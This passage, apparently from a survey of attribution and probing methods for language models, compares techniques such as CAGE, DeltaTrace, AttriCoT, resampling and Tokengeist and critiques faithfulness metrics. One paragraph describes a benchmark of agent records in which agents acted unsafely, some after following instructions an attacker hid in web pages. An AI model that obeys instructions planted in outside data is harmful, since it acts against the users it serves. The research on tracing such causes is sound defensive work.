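Longer paths can matter a great deal. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar closed form for models that read images as well as text, with a factor that sets the weight of longer paths. In one example, an image patch showing an officer's cap influences the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct scores rank this patch 164th of 176. Following only the strongest path raises it to 51st, and adding up all paths raises it to 2nd. Yuan and colleagues chose this example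 to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the difference is this large.

To explain several tokens together, CAGE adds their rows of $Y$. The prompt scores in each row sum to 1, so every explained token gets equal weight, and a comma counts as much as a number. CAGE does weight intermediate steps by their influence.

Walker and Ewetz call CAGE's graph an attribution graph, a term researchers also use in circuit tracing. The nodes in circuit tracing are features inside the network, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country that contains the Louvre might represent "France" internally but write only "Paris". A circuit-tracing graph could include a node for France, while CAGE's graph could only connect the words of the question to "Paris". Walker and Ewetz don't present their graph as a picture of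 the model's internal computation.

### Tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with plain sums on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They used five underlying attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, ReAGent and sentence-by-sentence erasure, and scored whole sentences to save computation. They tested on three datasets. In Facts, the model lists three of nine claims from its prompt. Math consists of short word problems with copies of "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. MorehopQA requires the model to combine facts from several passages.

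Their headline figures, an average gain of 40 per cent and a maximum of 134 per cent, come from one metric, attribution coverage, on the Math dataset. The metric assumes that all the original sentences of a problem matter about equally. If there are four, each should receive a quarter of the credit, and a sentence counts as covered if its share is between 12.5 and 37.5 per cent. The largest gain was for ReAGent on Qwen 3 4B, where coverage rose from 0.196 to 0.458.

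Most of the improvement was in methods that remove or replace text. For Integrated Gradients and its attention-weighted version, each tested on four models, coverage rose by only about 6 per cent on average and fell slightly in three of the eight cases. Coverage is also higher when credit is spread evenly, and following many paths may spread it evenly whether or not the model used every sentence.

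The deletion tests don't depend on that assumption. Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentences, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, though the gains were smaller, averaging 11 per cent for Facts and MorehopQA and 16 per cent for Math.

### What propagation assumes

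Multiplying edge weights assumes that influence is linear, meaning that whatever influenced a step also influenced everything that depends on it, in the same proportions. Suppose a model writes "Anna bought 12 apples on Tuesday" and later uses only the 12. At the sentence level, CAGE credits both the part of the prompt that gives the number and the part that mentions Tuesday. Working with single tokens reduces this problem, but even one token's hidden state can carry several pieces of information.

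Making each row sum to 1 creates a different problem. If someone asks how many inches are in 3 feet, the model might write "a foot is 12 inches" and then "36". The 12 comes from knowledge stored in the model's weights, which have no node in the graph, so all the credit for it goes to the prompt, probably to words such as "inches" and "feet". Those words did cause the model to recall the fact, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the prompt supplied the number. Normalisation also hides how much the context mattered in total. Raw scores of 0.002 and 0.001 become 0.67 and 0.33, as do scores of 2 and 1.

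Leaving out the normalisation isn't a good solution. If the raw scores are changes in log-probability, multiplying two of them doesn't give another change in log-probability, and the products can grow very large along long paths. Walker and Ewetz saw such growth in an example from Facts. In a test with Qwen 3 8B on 100 MorehopQA questions, though, normalisation helped only one of their two methods. It lowered the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) from 0.212 to 0.186 with erasure, but raised it from 0.346 to 0.351 with attention-weighted Integrated Gradients.

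CAGE also discards negative scores, which represent inhibition. Walker and Ewetz removed them because propagating them made signs flip repeatedly and erased the influence of important sentences. But negative scores can be the most informative ones, as with the ban on commas that Tan and colleagues studied. Inhibition can also pass through a reasoning step. For example, part of a prompt may suggest a wrong first guess, which then makes the correct answer less likely.

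*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps negative scores by following the effect of a prompt change through the network instead of multiplying edges between tokens. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. It then works backwards from the difference in the response's log-probability, dividing it among the inputs to each operation. For a product $ab$, each factor's share is its change times the average of the other factor's two values. If $a$ goes from 1 to 3 and $b$ from 2 to 5, the product rises by 13, of which $2\times3.5=7$ goes to $a$ and $3\times2=6$ goes to $b$.

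The resulting scores add up to the measured change, so a response that barely depends on the prompt has a total near zero. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had a lower area under the deletion curve than all six other methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On mathematics problems the area was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for the next best, FlashTrace, which traces influence through a limited number of reasoning steps. Liang and colleagues did not compare DeltaTrace with CAGE. They also keep the response's words the same in both runs, so the scores can't show which steps the model would have written after a different prompt.

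### Removing a step or writing it again

A more direct way to find out whether a reasoning step matters is to change it. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this with a method called AttriCoT. It removes one unit of the prompt or response, such as a sentence, leaves all the other text as it was, and measures how much less likely each later unit becomes. It then fits a linear equation to the average log-probability per token of each response unit $y_t$:

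$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log P(y_t)\approx\gamma_t+\sum_s\alpha_{st}\,I(x_s)+\sum_{r<t}\beta_{rt}\,I(y_r)$$

Here $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing, $x_s$ is a unit of the prompt, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the attribution scores. By default, AttriCoT removes each unit once, which gives exactly as many distinct measurements as unknowns. Without the optional penalty on large weights, each score is therefore the drop caused by removing that unit. This is leave-one-out again, so AttriCoT can miss a result that the model states twice.

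The equations also can't be chained together to find indirect influence, because each one gives the probability of a sentence but takes as input whether earlier sentences are present. Knowing that a step made the next one less likely doesn't determine what the model would have written instead.

Resampling can answer that question. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, keep the text before a sentence and let the model write the sentence and everything after it again, 100 times. They compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that include the original sentence. If the new sentence means much the same as the old one, the comparison reveals little, so they keep only cases where it differs:

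$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

$A$ is the final answer with the original sentence $S_i$, $A'$ is the answer after resampling, and $T_i\not\approx S_i$ means that the replacement sentence $T_i$ is dissimilar to the original.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried blocking all attention from later tokens to one sentence and measuring how the predictions for the existing text changed. The three interventions hold different things fixed:

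| Intervention | What changes | What stays fixed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (Wei and colleagues) | one unit disappears | all other text | probability of each later unit |
| Attention blocking (Bogdan and colleagues) | later tokens can't attend to one sentence | all text | next-token predictions in later sentences |
| Resampling (Bogdan and colleagues) | the sentence and everything after it | text before the sentence | distribution of final answers |

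In the pencil example, removing "3 × 12 = 36" should make "36 − 6 = 30" less likely, because the text no longer shows where the 36 came from. Removing it may have little effect on the final sentence, because the model can still copy the 30. Resampling from the first calculation might show that the step has almost no importance, because the model would probably multiply 3 by 12 in some other wording. These results would all be correct, because they measure different things. The calculation supports the next line, but the model can reach 30 without that exact sentence.

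Bogdan and colleagues saw this difference in the types of sentence that mattered most. Calculations had the largest effect when they interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. With resampling, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model went back on an earlier idea, consistently mattered more than calculations. This may be because many of the calculations follow almost automatically once the model has chosen a plan.

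Attention blocking and resampling agreed only weakly about which sentences influenced which others. The average rank correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling includes effects that pass through newly written steps, and random variation between samples also lowers the correlation. The main experiments used one 14-billion-parameter model and 20 traces from ten mathematics problems. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. On a problem it almost always solved, resampling would give nearly every sentence a score of zero.

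Even resampling can underestimate a step's influence on the answer. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), models often bring back the content of a removed sentence later in the trace. The model then has the same information when it answers, so the answer may not change. *Thought Branches* proposes a stricter measure that uses only traces from which the content is absent throughout.

Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so testing every sentence of one trace would take 14,400 continuations and around 30 million new tokens. AttriCoT would need only about one forward pass per sentence, or roughly 150 in total.

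Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets. They removed the highest-ranked units and measured how far the log-probability of later units fell. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the area under the curve of this drop was 3 to 19 per cent larger for AttriCoT than for the better version of attention blocking, depending on the model. This test favours AttriCoT because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT uses to score units. Asking a language model to rank the units did much worse.

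AttriCoT's scores also suggest that the prompt's influence, relative to that of earlier reasoning, was strong on the first sentences, then weakened, and grew again somewhere between the middle and 80 per cent of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the later rise may come from models checking a provisional answer against the question, but they have not yet confirmed this.

### Tracing a claim through an agent's steps

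An agent is a language model that works over many steps, often using tools such as a database or a booking system. Its final message may repeat something from an earlier message, which itself summarised a tool's output. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". A single round of attribution gives the highest score to the previous turn, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The claim comes from an earlier message in which the agent decided that the customer was eligible. That decision relied on the customer's health reason for cancelling and on an insurance field in a tool result that the agent had looked up using the customer's ID.

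Tokengeist finds such chains by repeating the attribution at each step. It scores all earlier turns for the chosen claim and keeps up to three. If a turn came from the user or the system prompt, the trace stops there. If it came from the agent, Tokengeist repeats the attribution for that turn. A tool's output has no attention weights, so Tokengeist moves directly to the agent's message that called the tool. It stops after eight steps and keeps only edges that score at least 85 per cent of the strongest edge from the same turn.

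CAGE calculates how much credit to give each prompt token, while Tokengeist shows which parts of the text to examine. The two share a weakness. Tokengeist, for example, explains an agent's whole earlier message even if the final claim used only one detail from it.

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, with a reference graph for each claim. The table gives percentages for one of the benchmark's two parts, customer-service conversations from TauBench. Source recall is the share of original sources that a method finds. Edge F1 measures how well the method recovers the links between turns, with a penalty for wrong links.

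| Scoring method | Edge F1, single round | Edge F1, repeated | Source recall, single round | Source recall, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention, Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 52.5 | 18.6 | 89.1 |
| Text similarity | 10.3 | 14.7 | 39.8 | 76.5 |

Part of the improvement comes from repetition itself, because a single round returns at most three turns, all linked directly to the claim, while the reference graphs for these conversations are almost seven links deep on average. Text similarity also reaches 76.5 per cent source recall without using anything from inside a model, so a trace can find most sources just by going back far enough. Edge F1 is better evidence for using attention, because text similarity recovers few of the correct links even when repeated.

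To build the reference graphs, GPT-5.4 selected the claims, four GPT models independently traced their sources, and a majority vote among three of them determined the final graphs. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 graphs from the first model, and people resolved the 1.1 per cent of cases in which no two models largely agreed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark measures agreement with these annotations, not with the causes inside the model. In the TauBench test, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, but much smaller models supplied the attention weights. The traces therefore show where the information in a claim appeared earlier, which helps in checking the claim but doesn't establish what GPT-4.1 relied on. When the smaller models attributed conversations they had generated themselves, repeated attribution still did much better than a single round.

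In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) study what caused an agent to act as it did. Their benchmark has 1,351 records of agents' actions. In 409 the agent carried on with the user's task, in 532 it did something unsafe, and in 410 it refused. Each record has one labelled main cause, such as a user's request or an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page. Some unsafe actions also have labels for intermediate steps.

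They tested leave-one-out and an incremental method, which reveals the record one step at a time and scores each step by how much it raises the log-probability of the action. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first, depending on whether the cause came immediately before the action or earlier:

| Behaviour | Incremental, immediately before | Incremental, earlier | Leave-one-out, immediately before | Leave-one-out, earlier |
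|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's task | 100% | 47% | 100% | 12% |
| Unsafe action | 41% | 30% | 85% | 37% |
| Refusal | 18% | 13% | 95% | 45% |

The perfect scores mean little, because in those cases only the system component and the user's request came before the action. Leave-one-out's drop to 12 per cent is more informative. After several steps, the agent's own actions usually make its task clear, so removing the original request may hardly affect the next action. This is the same problem as with Tom's pencils. The incremental method scores the request before those later steps appear, which may be why it does better.

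A language model also wrote the labels for this benchmark. Automatic rules checked that each cause came before its effect, and another language model reviewed the content. Chen and colleagues mention human review but don't describe how it worked. They accept that some records have more than one reasonable explanation, so a method can lose points for choosing a real cause that isn't the labelled one.

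Results on the labelled intermediate steps show the same bias towards recent text. On the AgentDojo records, where attackers plant instructions in outside data, leave-one-out ranked 80 per cent of the steps that carried out an unsafe action among its top three, but only 23 per cent of the earlier steps through which the attacker's influence had spread. However, only 30 records had labels for those earlier steps.

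## Testing whether attribution scores are faithful

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a large language model, so researchers usually test a method by checking what its scores predict. Removing a high-scoring word should change the output more than removing a low-scoring one. Most comparisons between methods so far rely on such tests, and the results depend partly on how researchers remove the words.

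### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes tokens in order of attribution score, highest first. The faster the target score falls, the better the ranking. An insertion test starts from a blank prompt and adds the tokens back in the same order, so a good ranking restores the output quickly. The area under or over the resulting curve summarizes each method in one number.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use one set of top-scoring tokens, $R$, instead of a whole curve:

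$$\text{comprehensiveness}=F(x)-F(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=F(x)-F(R)$$

Here $F(x\setminus R)$ is the target score without those tokens, and $F(R)$ is the score with only those tokens. A good set has high comprehensiveness, because the output depends on it, and sufficiency near zero, because it can produce the output alone. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same set. In the earlier example, either sentence A or sentence B was enough for the model's response. If $R$ contains only A, its sufficiency is 0, the best result, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result, because removing A still leaves B.

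With generated text, the tester also has to decide what to do with the response. Nguyen proposes removing only tokens that were allowed to receive credit, leaving everything else fixed, and measuring the same target score that the attribution explained. To test which English words led to "noir" in "Le chien est noir", the tester would delete words from the prompt, keep "Le chien est", and recompute the log-probability of "noir". To test an attribution for a whole response, the tester would re-score the original response, because letting the model write a new one would answer a different question.

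Even a carefully matched test may not produce a stable ranking of methods. Huang and Chan ran insertion tests on Llama-3.1-8B, adding 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and measuring how likely the predicted label was to differ from the original. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better. On film reviews, Value Zeroing, which blanks out a token's representation and measures the effect, scored 0.083, compared with 0.136 for the plain gradient and 0.172 for random scores. On yes/no questions about a passage, the gradient did better than Value Zeroing, scoring 0.100 against 0.190, and Value Zeroing was not much better than random scores at 0.209.

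As with AttriCoT, deletion tests favour methods that compute their scores by deletion. The effects these methods measure are real, but the test is a less independent check on them than on gradient-based methods.

### Text unlike anything in training

Deleting the four content words from "The film was long and the plot was thin" leaves "The was and the was", and such text is rare in a language model's training data. If the model's prediction changes, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strange input, and a deletion test can't show which. Models like BERT are trained on text with masked words, but a model trained only to predict the next token isn't trained to handle gaps.

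Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried to avoid the problem by having a second language model, the editor, write natural replacements. They hid 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens in each training text and trained the editor to restore them, given the text's label, such as "positive". To test an attribution method, they hid the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, gave the editor the opposite label, and let it fill the gaps. If this didn't change the studied model's prediction, they hid another 10 per cent, up to 50 per cent in total. The method that needs the fewest replacements to change the prediction is the most faithful.

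They used two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one trained to follow instructions in general. To identify altered inputs that were unnatural for the model, they measured the probability it assigned to 200 original texts and flagged any altered text that was less probable than 99 per cent of them. The table gives the share of altered texts flagged on a sentiment dataset. Each range covers three attribution methods, and the range in the first row also covers three editors.

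| How the important tokens were replaced | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by an editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Replaced with an unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Left in place, with attention to them blocked | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

The replacement method also affected which attribution methods ranked highest. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors produced similar rankings, while the other replacements produced rankings that agreed poorly with the editors' rankings and with each other. Two researchers testing the same attributions on that model could therefore recommend different methods if one deleted tokens and the other masked them. For the fine-tuned model, all seven replacements produced similar rankings.

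Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unnatural inputs, because it discards some general knowledge of language that the task doesn't need. The fine-tuned model's low percentages therefore don't mean that its inputs were natural. "The was and the was" is equally odd whichever model receives it. The instruction-tuned column is the relevant one for attribution on a general-purpose assistant.

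With the editors, scoring tokens by the length of the gradient worked well on the fine-tuned sentiment model. It required replacing 32 to 36 per cent of tokens, compared with 44 to 46 per cent for random scores. Integrated Gradients did no better than random scores, though it used only five points on its path, far fewer than usual. On the instruction-tuned model, no method consistently beat random scores at explaining how the model classified news articles.

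Editors can also bias the comparison between attribution methods. They learn from labelled texts which words usually make a review positive or negative, so they are good at changing words like "dull" and "moving". Suppose a model relies on an odd cue, such as the length of the review or a stray header. A faithful attribution would point to the cue, but the editor might not be able to change it, and the method would look worse than one that points to "dull". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention a related risk that the editor may flip the label by exploiting a shortcut. They tested only classification, and an editor for open-ended responses would need a target other than the opposite label.

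### Soft perturbation and its bias

Zhao and Shan evaluated ReAGent with two metrics that use the scores as probabilities. Each token $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS (normalised soft sufficiency), the tester keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. For Soft-NC (normalised soft comprehensiveness), the tester keeps the embedding with probability $1-s_i$, so high-scoring tokens are more likely to be set to zero.

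The Hellinger distance measures how far the next-token distribution moves from $p$ to $p'$:

$$H(p,p')=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big[\sum_{v}\big(\sqrt{p(v)}-\sqrt{p'(v)}\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens. Let $\Delta_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they tend to go. As Huang and Chan give the definitions,

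$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher scores are better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. If $\Delta_0=0.8$, $\Delta_{\text{keep}}=0.2$ and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}=0.6$, both metrics are 0.75. Soft-NS can't exceed 1, but Soft-NC can, because removing some of the tokens sometimes moves the distribution further than removing all of them.

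With this formula, each sample either keeps a token whole or blanks it out completely. The randomness is meant to avoid the harsh edits of a deletion test, but it softens them only in the average over many samples, and every input the model reads still has many tokens blanked out. Huang and Chan accept that such inputs may differ from natural text.

They found a more serious problem in how many tokens the metrics keep. The expected share is the average score:

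$$\hat\pi=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i$$

Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another ranks them the same way but gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. On average, Soft-NS keeps 80 per cent of the tokens for the first method and 20 per cent for the second. Soft-NC removes the same percentages, so the first method does better on both metrics. A method that gave every token a score of 0.99 would provide no information about which tokens matter, yet it would do almost perfectly on both, since Soft-NS would keep nearly everything and Soft-NC would remove nearly everything.

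This happens in practice. Huang and Chan report the original metrics for Llama on film reviews:

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores came second on Soft-NS, ahead of every established method, apparently because they kept the most words.

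### Keeping the same number of tokens

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target share $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\,\alpha}=\pi$$

They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the curve. For $\pi=0.5$, the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 need $\alpha\approx3.28$ and become 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31. The scores 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 need $\alpha\approx0.42$ and become 0.61, 0.51 and 0.38. Both sets then keep half of the tokens, so neither has the advantage of keeping more.

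The two sets still differ, and the one that started higher now separates the tokens more sharply. Its original scores were just the lower ones plus 0.6. The corrected metrics therefore still depend on how a method scales its scores, even when the ranking doesn't change. Huang and Chan consider this a strength because they want scores to work as calibrated probabilities of importance. Calibration matters less to someone who only wants to know which words to look at first.

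They also distinguish two ways of running the model on the altered input. The model can either recompute its attention weights or reuse those from the original input, in which case blanking a token changes only the content that other positions read from it. In the earlier prompt that lists several people's jobs and asks about Anna's, blanking "Anna" in the question might change little with fixed attention, because the model still reads from the position of her job. With recomputed attention, the model might no longer find that position. A method that credits "Anna" could therefore look right when attention is recomputed and wrong when it is fixed.

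With recomputed attention, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, so the correction worked as intended. The averages of the real methods were within 0.02 of each other on each model, except for ReAGent, which did worse. The real methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the tokens. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do these tasks at all or because the methods put the very top tokens in the wrong order.

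ReAGent's poor result contrasts with Zhao and Shan's finding that it was consistently the most faithful. Huang and Chan limited its number of rounds to save computation, which may partly explain the difference. The bias in the original metrics may also have contributed, but nobody can tell without knowing how many tokens each method kept in the earlier comparison.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. It scored 0.919 on the first, where the runner-up scored 0.887, and 0.520 on the second, where the runner-up scored 0.517. Its lead on the first model comes from the dataset of yes/no questions, where the values were far above 1. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55, slightly below plain attention and Value Zeroing at 0.57. On the second model, random scores averaged 0.499, higher than input times gradient at 0.493. With fixed attention, Grad-ELLM kept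 its lead on one model but fell behind six other methods on the other.

Huang and Chan also tuned Grad-ELLM, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. For each dataset and model, they chose the number of layers to combine that performed best, and their layer analysis used the same corrected metrics as the evaluation. The margins are so small that this tuning could account for some of them.

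### An irrelevant story and a relevant passage

A benchmark can label the tokens that ought to matter instead of altering the input. Pramanik and colleagues built one with 2,000 examples to evaluate HETA. Each example joins part of a story to a short science passage and ends with a question about the passage. In one, a woman returns to her village after a winter storm, and the passage says that photosynthesis occurs primarily in the leaves. The question is where in the plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. The attribution explains the first token of the model's answer, "leaves", so the passage should get the credit, not the story.

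GPT-4o and GPT-5 each marked which tokens in the passage were necessary for the answer, and the benchmark uses the tokens that both marked. One table caption describes these labels as human annotations, but people checked only a sample of 200 examples. In that sample, about 93 per cent of the marked tokens were correct, and the labels covered about 88 per cent of the tokens people considered necessary.

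The score, called Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), is the credit on the marked tokens minus the credit on the story:

$$\mathrm{DSA}=\sum_{i\in\text{marked}}a_i-\sum_{j\in\text{story}}a_j$$

The attributions $a$ add up to 1 over the story and the passage. If a method gives 0.5 to the marked tokens, 0.3 to the rest of the passage and 0.2 to the story, its DSA is 0.3. The highest possible DSA is 1, when all the attribution is on the marked tokens.

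Yet Pramanik and colleagues report average scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and 3.35 to 3.78 for ReAGent. HETA's attribution scores are never negative, so they could not produce these averages if they added up to 1. The researchers may have multiplied the scores by some factor or normalised them differently, but they don't explain the scale. If the same unknown factor applies to every method, the ranking of the methods could still be right. The sizes of the differences have no clear meaning unless the scale is known.

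Even with a correct scale, DSA would measure agreement with annotated evidence, which may differ from what the model used. Because plants and leaves appear together in many texts, a model could answer the photosynthesis question from the question alone. A faithful attribution would then give most of the credit to the question and almost none to the passage. This would not show up in the benchmark, because it rescales the credit on the two paragraphs to add up to 1, however little they mattered. A model could also rely on unmarked words such as "chloroplasts", and a method that correctly reported this would lose points. Removing the passage and asking the question again would at least show which examples the model can answer without it.

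HETA also did far better than other methods on Soft-NC and Soft-NS. On GPT-J, with a dataset that puts distracting sentences between related words, it scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, compared with 1.68 for ReAGent. These are the uncorrected metrics, and Pramanik and colleagues don't report how many tokens each method kept. Their Soft-NS values run from −0.22 to 2.60, but Huang and Chan's formula only allows values from 0 to 1, so Pramanik and colleagues must be using a different version or scale. HETA's lead was small on an ordinary deletion test with the same model and dataset, where it scored 0.60, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method and 0.57 for ReAGent.

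### Completeness and the impossibility theorem

Even attributions that satisfy completeness exactly can leave basic questions about a model unanswered. Imagine a model with one input, $x$, which moves from a baseline of 0 to an actual value of 1. Compare these two functions:

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2$$

Both functions rise from 0 to 1 overall, so any complete method must give $x$ an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at $x=1$, the slope of $f$ is $+1$ and the slope of $g$ is $-1$, so you can't tell from the attribution alone whether a slight increase in $x$ would raise or lower the output.

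In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Linear means roughly that the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that, like $f$ and $g$, behave differently near the input but receive the same attributions. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, using the attributions to infer how the model responds to changes near the input can be no better than random guessing in the worst case.

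The one-input example shows why. Suppose someone who sees an attribution of 1 answers "the output would rise" with probability $q$. They are right with probability $q$ for $f$ and $1-q$ for $g$. These probabilities add up to 1 for any $q$, just as they would for a coin toss. Computing the attribution more accurately wouldn't help, because it is already exact.

The theorem concerns the worst case in a class of models, so it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people about the language models that companies train. It also doesn't cover methods that give up completeness, such as the plain gradient, which would give the correct answer for both functions in the example. Whether an attribution is right also depends on the question. If someone wants to know what happens when $x$ goes all the way back to the baseline, the attribution of 1 is exactly right for both $f$ and $g$. Bilodeau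 and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know about the model and then, where possible, running the model on suitable inputs to find out.

Scores that fail completeness can also be useful. Nguyen's scores for the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE failed it but usually beat random rankings in deletion tests. Completeness concerns the sum of the scores, while a deletion test uses only their order. Halving every score would leave half of the change unexplained without changing that order. Beating a random ranking is a weak test, though, because a ranking can pass it with several important tokens in the wrong place.

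A large completeness gap is still a reason to check the calculation. Nguyen found that using more points did reduce the gap on a diffusion language model, which does not switch between experts along the path.

### Whether attributions help people

An attribution can pass every perturbation test and still not help the person reading it. In Yin and Neubig's word-guessing study, explanations helped people only a little, and hardly at all when GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word. This is discouraging for debugging, which usually requires explaining the model's wrong choices.

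Predicting a word is also easier to test than debugging a text. Someone who debugs a summary has to find the mistake, work out which part of the document led to it, and fix it without breaking something else. A debugging study could give people faulty responses and measure how often they manage to correct them by editing the prompt. One group would see the real attributions, another would see random ones, and a third would see none. The random group is important because any highlighting might make people read more carefully.

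Pramanik and colleagues tested a practical use of attribution scores without involving people. They hid the 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest scores and had a model check factual claims against the remaining text. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with HETA, 2.0 with ReAGent and 0.9 with Integrated Gradients. It rose with every method they tried, including attention rollout, which did badly on most of their other tests. They didn't report a result for hiding 60 per cent of the tokens at random, so some of the gain may come from giving the model less text.

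## Training probes on a model that is generating text

The probe on the sentiment classifier needed one hidden state and one label per review. A text generator computes a hidden state for every token it reads or writes, and the property of interest may not exist until the response is finished. The researcher must therefore choose which positions to read, what label to use, and whose text to run through the model.

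### Which hidden states to read

The hidden state at the last prompt token is available before the model has written anything, so a probe there can help decide whether to let the model answer. Probes on later tokens can track the response as the model writes it. If the response is "The capital is Paris", the model uses the state at "is" to predict "Paris", while the state at "Paris" is computed with that word as input. A probe that works only at "Paris" may therefore be detecting the word itself.

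A linear probe at a single position is the same logistic regression as before, $p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability.

The simplest way to use all $T$ tokens of a response is mean pooling, which replaces $h$ with the average state:

$$\bar h=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t,\qquad w\cdot\bar h+b=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w\cdot h_t+b)$$

The second equation holds because the probe is linear up to the final $\sigma$, so averaging the states gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. A mean-pooled probe therefore also provides a heatmap of token scores over the response. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it this way.

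Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes to predict whether a generated program would pass its tests, and compared probes that read different token positions. Four open models wrote the programs as solutions to two sets of coding problems. The table gives the results for Qwen3-Coder as AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct program above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The single-token probes are ensembles of decision trees, which did about as well as small neural networks. The last two rows use an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the hidden states in order.

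| Hidden states | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the response | 0.863 | 0.646 |
| First token of the code | 0.880 | 0.593 |
| Last token of the code | 0.903 | 0.684 |
| Last token of the response | 0.900 | 0.675 |
| All tokens from the start of the code | 0.890 | 0.652 |
| Ends of lines only | 0.882 | 0.671 |

Probes do better at late positions, as expected, since only the last tokens can carry information from the whole program. Reading the full sequence did not help. Klassert suggests that neighbouring states are so similar that the extra ones mostly add noise. On BigCodeBench, however, the line-end version beat the best single token for the other three models, by at most 0.027.

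Averages did much better in a different kind of test. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They then measured whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to images with similar representations in a vision model. The alignment score was 0.411 for the average over 128 generated tokens and 0.291 for the best single position. The average over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184, and averaging did not improve on the best late prompt tokens. The hidden states of early prompt tokens are computed without the rest of the caption, so including them can dilute the average.

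This score differs from probe accuracy because it compares all the main differences between states at once, while a trained probe can pick out one direction and ignore the rest. An average may therefore summarize a scene better even if the last token is a better place to look for a bug.

### Learning which tokens matter

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, use a single learned vector $q$, called the query:

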